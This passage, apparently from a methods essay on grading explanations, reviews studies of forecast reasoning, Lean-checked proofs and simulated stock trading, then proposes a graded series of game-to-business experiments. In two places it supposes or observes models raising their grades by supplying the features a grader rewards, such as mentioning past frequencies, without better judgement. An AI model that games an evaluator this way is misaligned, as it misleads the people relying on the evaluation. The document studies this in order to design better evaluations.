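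To measure *b* for mergers, a grader needs explanations known to be bad. Planting faults can produce some. But arithmetic slips and misquoted contracts are easier to plant than bad judgement, and probably easier to spot, so the measured rate is likely too low.

### Forecasts that later resolve

Some real-world judgements can eventually be checked. A forecast that a ceasefire will last until June can be marked right or wrong by July. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the reasons given for the forecast were good.

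Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster reasons well and says 70%, and another reasons badly and says 40%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The good forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while the bad forecaster scores 0.36 and 0.16. The bad forecaster therefore has the better score 30% of the time on one question, but only about 4% of the time over 25 independent questions like it.

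*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, each with a human-written explanation. GPT-4o scored every explanation for 60 patterns, such as the use of past frequencies or extreme confidence, and a statistical model combined the scores into one grade. The grade correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, where luck partly averages out. It was better at identifying weak forecasts than at telling good ones from excellent ones.

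People did worse than GPT-4o as graders. On 5,190 of the texts, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's grade. Their ratings rose with length (0.62), which was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because GPT-4o saw the forecast and the human raters saw only the reasons. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the reasons fit the forecast, which was one of the largest components of the grade.

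In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model's ratings of forecast reasoning were close to human ratings, with average differences below 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 4. Such agreement is less reassuring if the human raters partly reward longer explanations.

Karvetski and colleagues also ran the best available test of whether a grader still works in a new setting. They applied theirs, without retraining it, to a second forecasting study with different people, questions and answer format. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, nearly as high as in the first study. The outcomes came after GPT-4o's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized them. Human ratings did slightly better than the grader on single forecasts this time (0.19), but worse on forecasters (0.33).

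So a grader can still work when the setting changes. But both settings involved forecasting, and people wrote all the reasons. Karvetski and colleagues leave open whether this holds in other domains. A language model that has learned what raises the grade could also mention past frequencies in every answer without forecasting any better.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scored the outcomes, evidence and reasoning of models' forecasts separately. The models answered questions about past events using only articles published before a set date. The researchers then checked what share of each model's sources also appeared in a collection they had assembled after the event. When models searched for articles and drew a graph of causes, the share was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. With search alone, the shares were 63.7% and 61.5%, so good sources barely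 indicated a correct answer.

A reference assembled after the event favours reasons that point to what happened, so a sound reason for an outcome that didn't occur may get little credit. The reference for reasoning is also flawed, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked in it.

Memorization can distort scores here too. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, but 52.7% after Chi and colleagues removed those that opened before its training data ended. The remaining questions may have been harder, but a grader who kept the older ones could easily mistake recall for foresight.

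### Proofs that a computer can check

Proofs raise a different difficulty, because exact checking covers only part of what a reader wants. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, but not the prose that comes with the code.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports human assessments of prose proofs and the Lean code that people submitted with them. The prose proofs were correct 49% of the time when the code was complete and 11% of the time when it was incomplete, so complete code is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that the prose is correct.

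Lean's own verdicts are reliable, but using it to check proofs written in ordinary language introduces errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this. Experts judged 56 of 137 proofs fully correct, but the system passed only 41 of those 56 (73%), marking 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete. A chess grader that turns prose into code for an engine could reject good explanations in the same way.

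Readers may also fail to understand a valid proof. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) linked written proofs to formal versions that readers could explore. An instructor preferred these readers' descriptions of the proofs to those written by readers with the ordinary version, and they also answered other questions about the proofs correctly more often. On one of the two tasks, though, their descriptions weren't significantly more accurate. A proof checker can't detect any of these differences. Similarly, a chess engine may approve a main line that a student can't use.

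### Trading and business advice

Trading is closer to business. The goal is fairly clear and results arrive quickly, but luck strongly affects them. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models manage simulated accounts of Chinese shares from March to June 2026. Annotators compared each model's reasons with the material it could have seen at the time. To catch omissions, the researchers listed the key facts for each decision without looking at later prices or the model's report, which avoids the hindsight problem in *WorldReasoner*.

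The audit found at least one gap at 73% of the 1,070 points where a model traded. Most gaps concerned evidence, such as citing rising revenue as a reason to buy while ignoring large losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.84%, and had gaps at 68.3% of the points where it traded.

The audit had eight checks, some of them about orders and account balances, and it counted a gap if any check failed or if the records couldn't settle a claim. The 73% is therefore not the share of bad explanations. But the design would suit a merger memo, because it checks the model's reasons against what was known when the model gave them.

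Liu and colleagues also replayed the accounts without the trades that had evidence gaps, and the average return of the 12 models that traded rose by 8.86 percentage points. The gain is large, but the test covered only ten stocks over four months, and removing trades changes how long a model holds its shares. A few price movements could therefore account for much of the gain.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between the grades given to models' reasoning and their investment results. Groups of model agents chose portfolios, and GPT-5 graded their reasoning on logic, evidence, and treatment of alternatives and causes. Over 210 simulated runs, the grade's correlation was 0.03 with returns and 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. More structured prompts raised the average grade from about 0.72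 to 0.84 but didn't consistently raise returns.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for 0.07 would extend to about 0.20, which includes the 0.19 that Karvetski and colleagues found for single forecasts. The runs shared market scenarios, so the true interval is probably wider. The prompt experiment is more worrying. The prompts asked for what the grader rewarded, and the agents supplied it, so a higher grade after such a prompt may mostly result from the agents following instructions.

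*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found outdated figures, misread ratios and calculation errors in plausible-sounding investment recommendations. A careful reader could catch all of these. There appears to be no comparable study of advice on mergers, pricing or market entry, where people often agree on the figures but dispute how to interpret them.

### The missing experiment

There also appears to be no study that compares grades for the same models' strategic explanations in solved games and in open-ended decisions. Explanations of open-ended decisions are harder to grade because there is no known best answer to check them against. Experimenters could largely avoid this problem by turning a small game into a business case one step at a time, while a program continued to compute the best action without showing it to the model. The firm deciding whether to enter a market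 would work as the underlying game.

| Version | What the model sees | What the grader has |
|---|---|---|
| New game | Abstract rules, with every payoff and probability | The exact solution |
| Business case | The same numbers in a story about two firms | The same solution |
| Messy evidence | Reports of the rival's past behaviour in place of the probabilities | The best action given those reports |
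| Disputed goals | The same reports, with directors who want different things | The best action for each goal |
| Real decisions | Actual company documents from before the decision | Facts known at the time, and later outcomes |

Each of the first four versions differs from the one before in a single respect, so that change is the likely cause of any drop in quality. If a model explains the new game well but the business case poorly, the story is probably the cause. If it fails only when the probabilities are removed, its game score is a poor measure of how it handles evidence.

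The experimenters would generate new decisions, so that none could have been memorised, and ask every model to explain the same ones. In half of the cases, they would supply the best action, to separate explaining from choosing. Graders who don't know which model wrote a text would check its claims, its omissions and whether its reasons support the recommendation. The graders would also receive texts with planted faults in every version, to show directly whether a judge's *a* and *b* stay the same as the setting changes.

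Before collecting the later grades, the experimenters would use each model's explanation score on the new game to predict its error rate on the other versions. They should also predict that error rate from a general ability test and from how well the model chooses actions. If the explanation score predicts no better than these two measures, the game test identifies capable models rather than good explainers.

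Estimating this correlation precisely would require many models. With 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, and including models from the same family would widen it further. Even a strong correlation would only support ranking the models. Using the score as an error rate would require the predicted rates to match the actual ones.

The experimenters would use a separate group of models to test whether the habit of explaining games well carries over to the cases with messy evidence and disputed goals. They would train some copies of a model on good explanations of games and others on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare them on those cases. If only the copies trained on explanations improved, that training would have caused the improvement.

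The real decisions should include forecasts and trades that resolve within months, with enough of them for luck to average out. The experimenters would have to fix the list of relevant facts before any outcome is known. For a one-time merger, they could grade whether the explanation gets the facts right, what it omits, and whether its reasons support its recommendation, but not whether the company should have merged. Their best estimate of how often the model gets such judgements wrong would come from the simulated cases.
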